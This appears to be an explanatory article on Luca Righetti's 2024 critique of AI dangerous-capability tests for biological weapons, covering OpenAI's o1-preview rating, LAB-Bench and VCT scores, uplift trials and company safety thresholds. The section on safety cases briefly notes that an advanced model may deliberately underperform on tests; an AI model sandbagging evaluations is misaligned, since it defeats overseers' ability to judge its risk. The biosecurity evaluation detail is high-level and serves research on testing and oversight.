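# Luca Righetti's 2024 critique of dangerous-capability tests for AI

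## The August 2024 post and its argument

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could do something that causes severe harm, or help a person do it. Much of this testing concerns biological weapons. Language models contain a great deal of biological knowledge, and people fear that one could guide someone with little or no laboratory training through work that has so far needed specialists. Luca Righetti (2024) argued in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that the tests then in use were too easy to show whether a model could do this. He thought a model that clearly failed them was probably safe, but passing them left it unclear whether a model was dangerous, and few people would accept expensive precautions on such weak evidence.

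Righetti published the essay on 20 August 2024 as a guest post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog of Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper. A copy appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, and Righetti later posted the essay himself on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. When the essay came out, he worked for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk among other causes. He now leads a team on national-security risks at GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

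### What companies used the tests for

By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted voluntary safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company commits itself to stronger safeguards. Holden Karnofsky explains the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Protection against weapons misuse is difficult and costly, and a model that poses no such risk doesn't need it. So a company names a "tripwire" capability in advance and puts the protection in place only if a model turns out to have that capability. The protection includes securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who obtains the weights can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, so the owner of a dangerous model has to guard them against theft and not publish them.

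Testers check for the tripwire with proxy tests, which are easier or safer tasks that stand in for the real one, because they can't let a model help build a real weapon. If the model can't do those tasks, they conclude that it is safe to release. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. They compare the model to a robber who won't steal the diamond because the robber is an infant.

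The argument requires more than a low score, though. On their account, a red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker, must first work out how users could do harm with the model, and be about as good at this as real attackers. Next, there must be proxy tasks that any model capable of the harm would pass. The model must fail these even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, and there must be reason to think that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has. Finally, the model must remain incapable of the harm for as long as it is in use, while users build new tools around it.

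Actual practice in 2024 was more modest. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published in January 2024, OpenAI recruited 100 people. According to The Decoder, 50 were biologists with doctorates and experience in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical materials, and 50 were undergraduates who had taken at least one college biology course. They did written tasks, and OpenAI looked for uplift, the amount by which people do better with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. It found "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, too small to be conclusive. In the system card for GPT-4o, the report published with that model in 2024, OpenAI rated the model's biological risk "Low", again based on how well experts and novices answered written questions.

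### Four tests, each harder than the last

Righetti asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of an AI company who wants to know whether its newest model is dangerous, and then presents a series of tests.

Righetti starts with general biology, where models already scored among the top 1% of people who sit the Biology Olympiad. That shows broad knowledge of the subject, but a sceptic can reply that the test rewards facts anyone could look up, and that making a weapon takes more specialised knowledge.

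So the executive asks experts for questions that can't be answered with a web search. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) did roughly this in spring 2024. It tested five public models on more than 600 unpublished questions about basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and laboratory automation. To set an expert baseline, it gave the same test to people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the people.

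Righetti's summary of this result is slightly imprecise. He describes the comparison group as PhD students, though they were more qualified than that, and he calls the test "Google-proof", though the answers to the basic-biology questions are in textbooks and online. The baseline also used few experts. Two answered each basic-biology question, three answered each question in chemistry and automation, and eleven divided the advanced biology questions among them. These details don't affect his argument that even a strong result on such a test would show only knowledge. AISI agreed, describing the questions as tests of knowledge retrieval and declining to call any model "safe" or "unsafe" based on them.

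Laboratory scientists follow protocols, detailed step-by-step plans that they have to adapt to their own lab and equipment. Righetti quotes the biologist Erika DeBenedictis, who compares a new protocol to a recipe that rarely comes out right the first time in someone else's kitchen. A harder test therefore gives the model a protocol and an account of what went wrong, and checks whether it finds the fault. The research company FutureHouse had built such a test as part of its LAB-Bench benchmark, with money from Open Philanthropy. Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, handled the grant. Models scored well below PhD-level researchers on it.

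A future model that also passed that test could solve an expert's problems, but a novice might not know what to ask or might be unable to carry out the answer. Someone who has never used a pipette will measure tiny volumes badly and contaminate the tip. People mostly learn this kind of practical know-how, called tacit knowledge, by doing, and rarely write it down. Righetti thought that acquiring it often takes months alongside experienced scientists.

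The last test on his list deals with this directly. Novices attempt biology tasks in a real wet lab, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. OpenAI had announced what looked like a study of this kind with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and AISI was also running uplift trials. It was far from obvious what these studies would find. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reported that models and web search mostly gave people the same information. Models were sometimes better at coaching and troubleshooting, but they were wrong so often that they might even set a novice back.

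A clear benefit in the lab would show that AI coaching helps with practical work as well as written tests, but Righetti still saw room for credible objections. The model might be able to teach someone to make a mild cold virus but not smallpox, which has a more fragile genome and takes more skill to assemble. Most terrorists lack professional laboratories, and working in a garage brings problems that a standard lab avoids. Someone who has mastered the biology also still has to get the materials and plan an attack.

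### What a pass and a failure each prove

Righetti concluded that all these tests have a "weird one-directionality". A model that fails them is probably safe, but success does not show that a model is dangerous.

The quiz is a proxy for the ability to coach a novice all the way to a weapon. Suppose that any model with that ability could also pass the quiz. Then a model that can't pass lacks the ability, but plenty of models might pass without having it. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by the share of dangerous models that pass divided by the share of harmless models that pass. Once nearly every new model passes, which researchers call saturation, that ratio is close to 1 and testers learn almost nothing from the result.

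Companies respond by making the next test harder. Each step is sensible on its own, but Righetti worried that a model could become dangerous when the only tests it had passed were ones everybody had learned to discount. The people who would have to lock down the weights or pause development could then call the evidence flimsy, and no better test would be ready.

He thought this might happen soon, perhaps in 2025 or 2026, if company executives were right about the pace of progress. His evidence included AISI's finding that model accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. He also cited Project Zero, a security team at Google, which reported a rise from 2% to 71% on a test of finding and exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. However, the 2% was GPT-3.5-Turbo's score in the original study, while GPT-4-Turbo scored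 71% using Naptime, Google's own framework for this task. The rise therefore reflects both a better model and better elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance.

The forecast has held up well, at least for written tests. By December 2025, AISI was reporting that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work.

How much it matters that a pass proves little depends on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that the case for costly measures must convince people who start out doubtful. He cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Clymer and colleagues don't require anyone to show that a model is dangerous, and instead ask the developer to make a safety case, a structured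 argument that a catastrophe is unlikely. If the model passes the proxy tests, the developer loses its easiest argument, that the model is unable to cause one, and needs another, for instance that monitoring and other controls would stop the harm. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year, and the article describes the same move to testing countermeasures. But no company in 2024 was legally bound to work this way, and under voluntary policies Righetti's assumption seems more realistic.

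The reassuring half of the claim is weaker than the post suggests. In the main text, the executive is relieved by the troubleshooting result and releases the model. But Righetti qualifies that result in a footnote. FutureHouse let its human experts use tools but gave the models none, so a model with web search or fine-tuning on similar questions might do much better. Clymer and colleagues require a model to fail even after fine-tuning, so by their standard this result doesn't support an inability argument. Similarly, part of the rise in the Naptime figures may reflect ability that the earlier set-up failed to bring out.

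Clymer and colleagues describe an asymmetry that runs the opposite way from Righetti's. They consider it easy to show that a model has a dangerous capability, because it only has to perform the proxy tasks. Showing that it lacks one is hard, because testers may not have found the right prompt or an advanced model may hold back on purpose. The two positions are compatible because they concern different gaps. Righetti's concern is that the proxy tasks differ from building a real weapon, which makes passing them weaker evidence of a dangerous capability. Clymer and colleagues are concerned that a model's score may understate its true ability on the proxy, so a failure is weaker evidence that the capability is absent. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart emphasize this second problem in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), arguing that a test gives a lower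 bound on what a model can do but little information about the upper bound.

A failed test is good evidence that a model is probably safe only if the model falls well short of the dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues ask for a margin of safety, which testers can demonstrate by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the task. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, has such a margin for almost any task, but a model that falls somewhat short of PhD researchers while working without a search engine does not. They rate the inability argument as strong evidence where it applies, but expect it to stop applying as models become more useful, because a system that could do half of all paid mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on the list.

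### The "gold standard" trial

Righetti's remedy was to work backwards. Decide first what result would persuade sceptics to accept very costly measures, then design towards it.

Righetti's hypothetical "gold standard" is a large randomized controlled trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half of them, chosen at random, have an AI mentor, and the other half have only the internet. Everyone gets $50,000 and access to a secure wet lab fitted out like a garage lab. They have to find and adapt a protocol, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks, and learn the manual skills themselves. They have perhaps three months, and anyone who succeeds wins a large payment.

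Nearly every feature responds to an objection from earlier in the post. The garage set-up addresses the objection about professional laboratories, the shopping addresses part of the one about acquiring materials, and the use of beginners addresses the one about tacit knowledge. The choice of virus is less satisfactory. If success with a cold virus is weak evidence that someone could make smallpox, so is success with any harmless virus, unless the organisers choose one that is about as hard to make as the dangerous kind.

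The safety changes that Righetti would allow make this tension worse. He suggests using a virus, such as the common respiratory virus RSV, that the organisers know to be defective and that could at worst cause mild, treatable symptoms. An expert could watch and step in before anything harmful happened. A trusted red team working with law enforcement could take over the riskiest parts, such as thinking up dangerous designs or getting hazardous DNA past synthesis companies' screening. These changes are sensible, but each removes some of the realism that was meant to make the trial convincing. Righetti accepts this, and thinks even a heavily adjusted trial would be a better guide than another slightly harder test.

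He also left open who counts as a non-expert and what threshold should cause alarm, such as 5% of participants succeeding or 50%. To show how arbitrary such thresholds can be, he cited OpenAI's January study, which treated a score of at least 8 out of 10 from an expert grader as a sign of increased concern. The researchers admitted that this threshold was fairly arbitrary and depended a lot on who did the grading.

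Detecting a 5% success rate would also take a large trial. Suppose 5% of the AI group succeeds and nobody in the internet group does. With 50 people in each group, that means two or three successes against none, which could easily happen by chance. Reaching the usual standard of statistical significance takes about six against none, so the trial would need around 120 people per group, and the $50,000 grants alone would come to $12 million. A smaller trial could miss an effect that most people would find alarming. The gold standard thus tends to reverse the usual asymmetry, because a pass would be very hard to dismiss, while a null result might mean only that the trial was too small.

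Karnofsky (2024) proposed something similar in a December sketch for the Carnegie Endowment. In his "limit eval", a model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. He grants that this would be expensive to run, and suggests that testers also use it as a reference for designing cheaper tests, so that a model that fails a cheaper test would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. Failing such a test would be better evidence that a model is safe than failing a biology quiz. Open Philanthropy itself later called for more demanding tests, arguing that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

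There is still a case for cheap tests. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a survey of what the companies were doing in 2024, argues that a full, high-quality test may waste money while a model is far from the capability in question, and may teach little if the score is near zero. This counts against running the hard test on every model, but not against designing it early, which is what Righetti mainly wanted.

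### Replies

One commenter on LessWrong thought it would be more accurate to ask for several levels of test, each matching a higher level of danger. Righetti's footnote about 5% and 50% partly fits this idea, since it treats danger as a matter of degree. The suggestion would also soften his main complaint, because a pass on the troubleshooting test could justify moderate precautions even if it couldn't justify a pause. Companies would still need to agree in advance which precautions go with which level.

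Another commenter attacked the weight that the post puts on hand skills, calling them "a very thin line of defense". The commenter, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, argued that many people have spent a month in a wet lab, some people with science degrees hold radical beliefs, and a layperson could pay somebody to teach the basic movements. The remark about recipes that fail the first time is also little comfort when many people could try, each more than once. This seems to be the most damaging of the replies. If it is right, the person to worry about is someone half-trained who lacks the specialist knowledge that models supply, and a pass on a written troubleshooting test is more alarming than Righetti allows. His trial would test the claim only in part, because it admits only beginners. It would show how fast they pick up the skills, but not how much AI helps a biology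 graduate.

A third reader asked what would follow if both groups did well. The answer in the thread was that this would be bad news, but AI would not be making the difference, so safeguards on models would probably be the wrong way to reduce the risk. That is correct but incomplete. The trial measures the effect of adding AI, and a high success rate with the internet alone would be a reason to look at other controls, such as those on the sale of DNA.

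Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a mathematical model in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that is relevant to Righetti's advice, though they do not mention him. They place tests on a single scale of danger and estimate an AI system's danger from the most severe test it passes. The chance of missing a system that has crossed a threshold is then exp(−S), where S is the combined sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. In one illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With moderately sensitive tests along the whole scale, testers miss the crossing just under 10% of the time. They miss it 40% of the time if the tests become nearly useless above level 6, and more than 80% of the time if the threshold lies beyond the point where good testing stops.

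The last case is close to the situation Righetti feared, with many easy tests and almost nothing above them. But Bova and colleagues also find that a tester who spends the whole budget on severe tests can't see the trend as capabilities rise, and may be unprepared when models reach the threshold. They recommend splitting a fixed budget between severe tests and tests near the current frontier. Righetti never proposed dropping the easier tests, but he wanted testers to spend less time proving that today's models are safe. By their analysis, that shift could go too far.

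Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out false positives, so whenever a system passes a test, the danger is real and the testers know it. Righetti is concerned with the next step, when decision-makers see the pass and don't believe it. Bova and colleagues come closest to this in their list of obstacles, which includes people under deadline pressure dismissing early warnings as false alarms. They agree with him on timing. The longer a good set of tests is delayed, the more money it takes, in less time, to have even a moderate chance of catching a dangerous system.

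## OpenAI's o1-preview as a test case, autumn 2024

Three weeks after Righetti's August post, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the system card, dated 12 September, OpenAI (2024) rated the model's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as "medium", up from "low" for GPT-4o a month earlier. OpenAI found that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not think the model could do the same for non-experts, because making such a threat takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

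Righetti examined the claim about non-experts in a second post on Planned Obsolescence in November. His August post had mostly argued that passing a test proves little about a model. OpenAI was arguing instead that o1-preview was safe because it had failed. Righetti accepts that kind of inference in principle, but he doubted that o1-preview had failed.

### What depended on the rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the policy in force at the time. It rated a model "medium" if the model meaningfully helped existing experts to create a known CBRN threat. A model was rated "high" if its help enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to do so. The novice in OpenAI's policy therefore has some relevant training. A model that enabled anyone at all, trained or not, would be "critical".

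OpenAI could release a "medium" model without special measures. It had promised not to deploy a "high" model until safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "medium", and to strengthen its security against theft of the model. Possible safeguards included removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and releasing it only to trusted users. These commitments also applied if OpenAI only forecast that a model would reach "high".

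OpenAI had a fair amount of evidence about experts. Biologists compared o1-preview's answers to long questions about biological threats with good answers from experts who had used the internet. They preferred the model's answers 72% of the time for accuracy and 74% of the time for ease of execution in a wet lab. Six other experts worked with the model for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. These results are slightly at odds with the claim about non-experts, since a procedure that specialists consider easier to carry out would presumably help a beginner too. However, the biologists were judging written answers, and nobody tried the procedures.

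OpenAI released o1-preview before its wet-lab study with Los Alamos had finished. In the meantime it used three multiple-choice tests as proxies for hands-on skills.

### The two questions

Righetti argues that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. If the test is harder than the real task, a model might fail it and still be able to help a novice, and if the model does fairly well, there is no failure to draw conclusions from.

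The table gives the published scores as percentages of questions answered correctly. OpenAI counted each model's most common answer over 32 attempts. The expert scores come from FutureHouse, which built ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios as part of LAB-Bench.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview without safety training | Near-final o1-preview with safety training | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
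| ProtocolQA | 108 | 57.4 | 74.5 | 73.1 (final version: 81) | about 79 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | unknown | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 | unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 36.4 | about 60 |

Righetti attributes the scores of 74.5%, 69.1% and 39.4% to the near-final version of the model, but they come from the version without safety training. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because a version that hasn't been trained to refuse is a better guide to what the model can do, and OpenAI is supposed to test such versions under its own framework.

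### ProtocolQA

This is the troubleshooting test from the August post. Righetti thinks it is easier than coaching a novice. It tests some of the tinkering that makes laboratory work hard, but it is multiple choice, so the correct answer is always among the options. A clear failure would therefore be solid evidence that a model can't help much in the lab.

But o1-preview did not clearly fail. The final version scored 81%, and experts with access to Google scored about 79%. With 108 questions, the margin of error on the model's score is about 7 points either way, so the gap between the two is well within it. OpenAI compared o1-preview only with its other models and did not mention the expert score, although FutureHouse had published it. It is also unclear whether the model had web access, as the experts did.

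In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes, reported on the full o1 model that followed o1-preview. US AISI ran the biology tests and found that o1 seemed weaker than experts on ProtocolQA. However, it scored the test differently. Its main figures don't use the model's most common answer over many attempts, and it gave the human experts credit for lucky guesses they might have made on questions they skipped, which raises the score a model has to match. Whether these models equal experts therefore depends partly on the scoring method. That is a reason to be careful with Righetti's comparison, but it doesn't make OpenAI's argument sound, because a model that matches experts under one reasonable method and falls somewhat short under another has not clearly failed.

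### The tacit-knowledge test

OpenAI made the second test with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens. Some of its questions require working in the field or tracking down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers. Others concern problems that people discover only by trying a protocol. Righetti guessed that this test was harder than ProtocolQA, though he couldn't be sure because neither organisation had published sample questions. If the questions cover details that a weapon-maker would need, a clear failure by a model could still be decent evidence of safety.

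OpenAI said that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o. o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%, an increase Righetti called pretty trivial. The safety-trained version of o1-preview scored the same as GPT-4o.

The bigger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 69% is good. The system card says the test is meant to show whether models can answer "as well as experts", but it gives no expert score. Experts might not score far above 69%, because difficult multiple-choice tests often contain bad questions. Righetti points out that only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, had uncontroversially correct answers. In the virology part of MMLU, another popular test, only 43% were free of errors. An average can also hide differences between pathogens. The same overall score would be much more worrying if the model got 90%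 on the 1918 influenza virus and 40% on smallpox than if it got about 69% on both.

### Cloning Scenarios

In the third test, the model reads about a multi-step experiment in which a biologist cuts, copies and joins pieces of DNA, then answers a question about the result, such as the length of the final strand. Experts, who need specialist software and typically take 10 to 60 minutes per question, get only about 60% right. This is the only test on which o1-preview was visibly behind the experts.

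Guessing would score about 20%, which is 40 points below the experts, and o1-preview's 39.4% covers just under half of that gap. Righetti gives the number of questions as 41, which implies a 95% range of roughly 24% to 54% for the model's score. But the system card and US AISI both give 33, which fits the score, since 13 right answers out of 33 make 39.4% and no whole number out of 41 does. With 33 questions, the range is about 23% to 56%.

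That range lies just below the expert score, but the expert score is also an estimate. If it has a similar error, the 21-point gap has a margin of about 24 points, and the model and experts could be equally good given these data. FutureHouse thought its experts could have done better with more effort, which would widen the gap. The short test may also explain why four of the five models in OpenAI's chart scored exactly 39.4%, which puzzled Righetti. Each question is worth three points, so related models are more likely to tie than they would be on a longer test.

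Even a clear failure on this test would be weak evidence about what novices can do. FutureHouse designed it to see whether AI could assist professional biologists with new research. Some viruses may need simpler cloning than the test's puzzles, and some CBRN weapons need none. The test also has little to do with troubleshooting or hands-on skills. A LessWrong commenter added that gene cloning isn't especially hard to learn, since much of the troubleshooting advice is already on YouTube. Of the tests, this is therefore the least clearly easier than the real task, and it is also the one o1-preview came closest to failing.

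### How much better could the model have done?

Righetti also argued that OpenAI's set-up probably understated what a person could achieve with o1-preview. The model had to answer each cloning problem in one go, whereas experts break such problems into smaller steps. A novice might get the model to solve a problem piece by piece, or to explain how to use the software.

Righetti's best evidence comes from an earlier OpenAI test. By his account of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), novices with only the internet scored 20–30% on long written questions about biological threats, while novices who also had GPT-4o scored 50–70%. Experts with the internet scored 30–50%. Yet the o1-preview card a month later seemed to show GPT-4o scoring as low as 0% on such questions when it answered alone. Righetti concedes that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading. If it didn't, the score a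 model gets when working alone is a very poor guide to how much it can help someone, and o1-preview worked alone on all three multiple-choice tests.

The experts also had DNA software that o1-preview lacked. OpenAI planned to let users connect its o1 models to outside tools, but hadn't said that it would repeat the test once they could. Righetti acknowledged that the available evidence on this point went against him. In November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included o1-preview for comparison. US AISI gave the models a programming environment with packages for handling DNA sequences and simulating cloning. The tools significantly improved o1-preview's answers to questions about sequences but had "no clear effect on cloning".

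This is weak evidence that tools can't help. The evaluators had tuned their set-up mainly for the two Claude models, and a test of 33 questions could reveal only a large improvement. In their December test of the full o1, tools again made little difference to single attempts, but when US AISI took the model's most common answer over 20 attempts with tools, it matched the expert score. The full o1 was a newer model, so this doesn't prove that o1-preview could have done the same in September, but it does show that the most reassuring of the three results quickly went out of date. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models have since passed human level on Cloning Scenarios, though they repeat the original caveats about the human score.

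A company can allow for this kind of improvement by forecasting it. Anthropic had done so for Claude 3, estimating a 30% chance that the model would cross one of its warning lines within three months. OpenAI's framework also calls for forecasts, but Righetti found nothing similar in the o1-preview card.

Righetti said that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of "high" risk, and that OpenAI might not be able to tell either, which seems right. He did not conclude that the model was dangerous. US AISI took a similar view of multiple-choice tests in general. It considered them useful mainly for revealing large gaps in a model's knowledge, and thought that a model at expert level called for other methods, such as studies of people working in a laboratory.

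Righetti credited OpenAI with defining its risk levels, raising the rating to "medium" and publishing enough for outsiders to check its reasoning, which other companies made much harder. He also disclosed that his employer, Open Philanthropy, had funded both FutureHouse tests. The funding doesn't seem to have made him lenient towards them, since he doubted whether Cloning Scenarios was relevant at all.

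### Replies

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the post publicly, though it did create an open-response version of ProtocolQA, as Laurent and colleagues mention.

The most substantial reply came from Igor Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, another test of whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Righetti had cited it in a footnote because o1-preview scored 36% on it, close to an estimated 38% for experts. Ivanov objected that tests of supposedly similar skills give inconsistent results. GPT-4o and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%, but scored 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-bench. He concluded that the tests might not measure what their makers think they measure, and said that no one knew why the results differed.

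Righetti replied that the results look more consistent when compared with the expert scores. Experts and o1-preview both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, so BioLP-bench may be twice as hard. Ivanov agreed that the o1-preview results were consistent but doubted that the experts were comparable, because he had used graduate students for lack of money, while FutureHouse had used PhD-level scientists.

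Righetti's answer is enough for his immediate purpose, because o1-preview scored close to humans on both tests and so clearly failed neither. But his answer doesn't explain the gap between Claude and GPT-4o, which matters for judging whether a test is easier than the real task. If nobody knows which skill a troubleshooting test measures, it is hard to be confident that any model able to coach a novice would pass it.

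A later reviewer on LessWrong thought the post had helped hold developers accountable and that its two questions were still useful for assessing system cards in 2025.

### Stating the assumptions

Also in November 2024, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) made a more general version of the argument in *Declare and Justify*. Like Clymer and colleagues, they point out that inferring safety from a model's failure on a proxy test assumes that any dangerous model would pass the test and that the testers have brought out the model's full ability. These assumptions closely match Righetti's two questions.

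Barnett and Thiergart also require testers to have considered every relevant route to harm, which Righetti mentions only briefly. OpenAI's "high" level covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, but the evidence it presented about novices was all biological. OpenAI said it focused on biology because the barriers to entry are lowest there. That is a reasonable place to start, but the tests would not show whether a model was better at teaching people to make chemical weapons.

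They propose that regulators require developers to publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. For o1-preview, OpenAI would have had to argue that any model able to coach a novice could also solve Cloning Scenarios, and that 32 attempts without specialist software were enough to show what the model could do. Both claims look weak when stated explicitly, and a reviewer could have objected to them before the release.

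Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. This is much harder to defend, because they also say that many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so the rule could halt a model without any sign that it was dangerous. They think the assumptions about misuse by people, which are the ones at issue with o1-preview, are easier to justify than those about AI systems acting on their own. Even without the power to halt development, a published list of assumptions would have given readers much of what Righetti had to piece together from charts and footnotes.

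## How companies' biology testing changed, 2025 to 2026

In the first half of 2025, language models overtook experts on a written test much harder than those OpenAI had used for o1-preview. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well models troubleshoot complex virology experiments. Many questions include images or depend on tacit knowledge, and the authors tried to write questions that a web search would not answer. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June 2025 review by the research group Epoch AI, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, the highest score at the time.

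The experts scored low partly because of the format. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct one and no others. Some problems are also so specialised that experts may not agree on the answer.

Working virologists get most of the VCT wrong, so a model could fail it and still know enough to help a beginner. This makes the test a poor fit for the first of Righetti's two questions, whether a test is clearly easier than the real task. A high score is more informative than a low one. Epoch AI thought beating experts on such a test made it more credible that models could help amateurs, though it remained wary of inferring this from any quiz. The VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of relevant virology knowledge and not of the ability to carry out an attack. The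 report also includes a newer test on human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

Models passed the tests on roughly the schedule Righetti had forecast. Companies had to decide what to do while it was still unclear whether the models had become dangerous.

### OpenAI adds expert scores

OpenAI published its system card for the full o1 model on 5 December 2024, a few weeks after Righetti's second post. The card contained much of what he had found missing from the o1-preview one.

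OpenAI had rewritten the 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. It gave the new version to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of wet-lab experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 57%. Every model scored below both. Since o1-preview had matched FutureHouse's experts on the multiple-choice version, having the right answer among the options may have raised the models' scores, although different experts took the two versions.

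The tacit-knowledge test now had an expert baseline too, with a median of 57% and a consensus of 80%. Every model beat the median. If the questions hadn't changed, o1-preview's score of 69%, which Righetti couldn't interpret, was also above the median, so o1-preview hadn't failed this test either.

OpenAI also added Ivanov's BioLP-bench, on which o1 scored 33–34%, slightly below both o1-preview and the experts. On SecureBio's 350 multiple-choice questions about virology troubleshooting, each with one correct option, o1 scored 59%, 18 percentage points above GPT-4o. Another new set contained 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had encountered in their careers.

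In another test, OpenAI asked models to act as laboratory assistants, for instance by ordering DNA online. The full o1 never completed an order, while the smaller o1-mini and the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% in some set-ups. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate such work. But since weaker models succeeded at the task, o1's low score may reflect the set-up rather than its ability. OpenAI did warn that its results were a lower bound on what the models could do.

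OpenAI again rated the model "medium" and repeated its earlier claim that models can't replace the hands-on skills a non-expert lacks. The evidence for this was better than before, but mixed. Biologists who compared written procedures judged o1's easier to carry out than an expert's 80% of the time. OpenAI's conclusion about novices therefore depended on its own judgment about manual skills, which none of the written tests measured.

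OpenAI published the new baselines a few weeks after Righetti's post, but it does not mention him in the biology section of the card, and it says it used the open-ended questions because they are harder and more realistic. At least some of the work had probably begun before his post, since a few weeks is a short time to recruit scientists and write new questions with outside virologists. He may have affected what OpenAI chose to publish, but the card contains no evidence of that.

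OpenAI's reporting on its biology tests stopped getting fuller in spring 2025. For o3 and o4-mini, it described four tests in a section that Epoch AI found substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier models had only ASL-2 protections, which included training to refuse dangerous requests and defences against opportunistic theft of the model's weights. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

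Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the stronger protections. Its policy requires them unless it can show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, which it had done for every earlier model but could not do for Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company started work on the measures in anticipation of future models, even though Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require them.

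Righetti worried that inconclusive tests would never persuade anyone to accept costly precautions. Anthropic avoided this problem by placing the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe, much as Clymer and colleagues recommend. This was easier because the precautions, though expensive, still allowed the company to sell the model. A pause in development would have cost far more, and being unable to rule out danger probably would not have been enough to bring one about.

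Part of the evidence on Opus 4 came from an uplift trial, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Like Righetti's proposed trial, this one compared people with and without a model, but the groups were very small and the participants only wrote plans.

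Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was confusing. The company defined total uplift as a multiple of the internet group's score and set the threshold at five times that score. The internet group scored 25%, so reaching the threshold required a score of 125%. If plans could score at most 100%, no model could reach it. Epoch AI noted that the scale might extend beyond 100%, but Anthropic had published neither its range nor the rubric. Anthropic also gave a figure of 0.8 for "raw uplift" without explaining the calculation. This agrees with the fivefold threshold if the company divided the gain by the assisted group's score, since (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8.

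The confusion did little harm in this case because Anthropic applied the protections anyway. It would have been serious if the company had cited the trial as proof of safety, because failing a test that is impossible to pass is not evidence that a model is safe.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. It treated the system as "high" in biology, the first time it had applied that level. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

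### Epoch AI's review of eight companies

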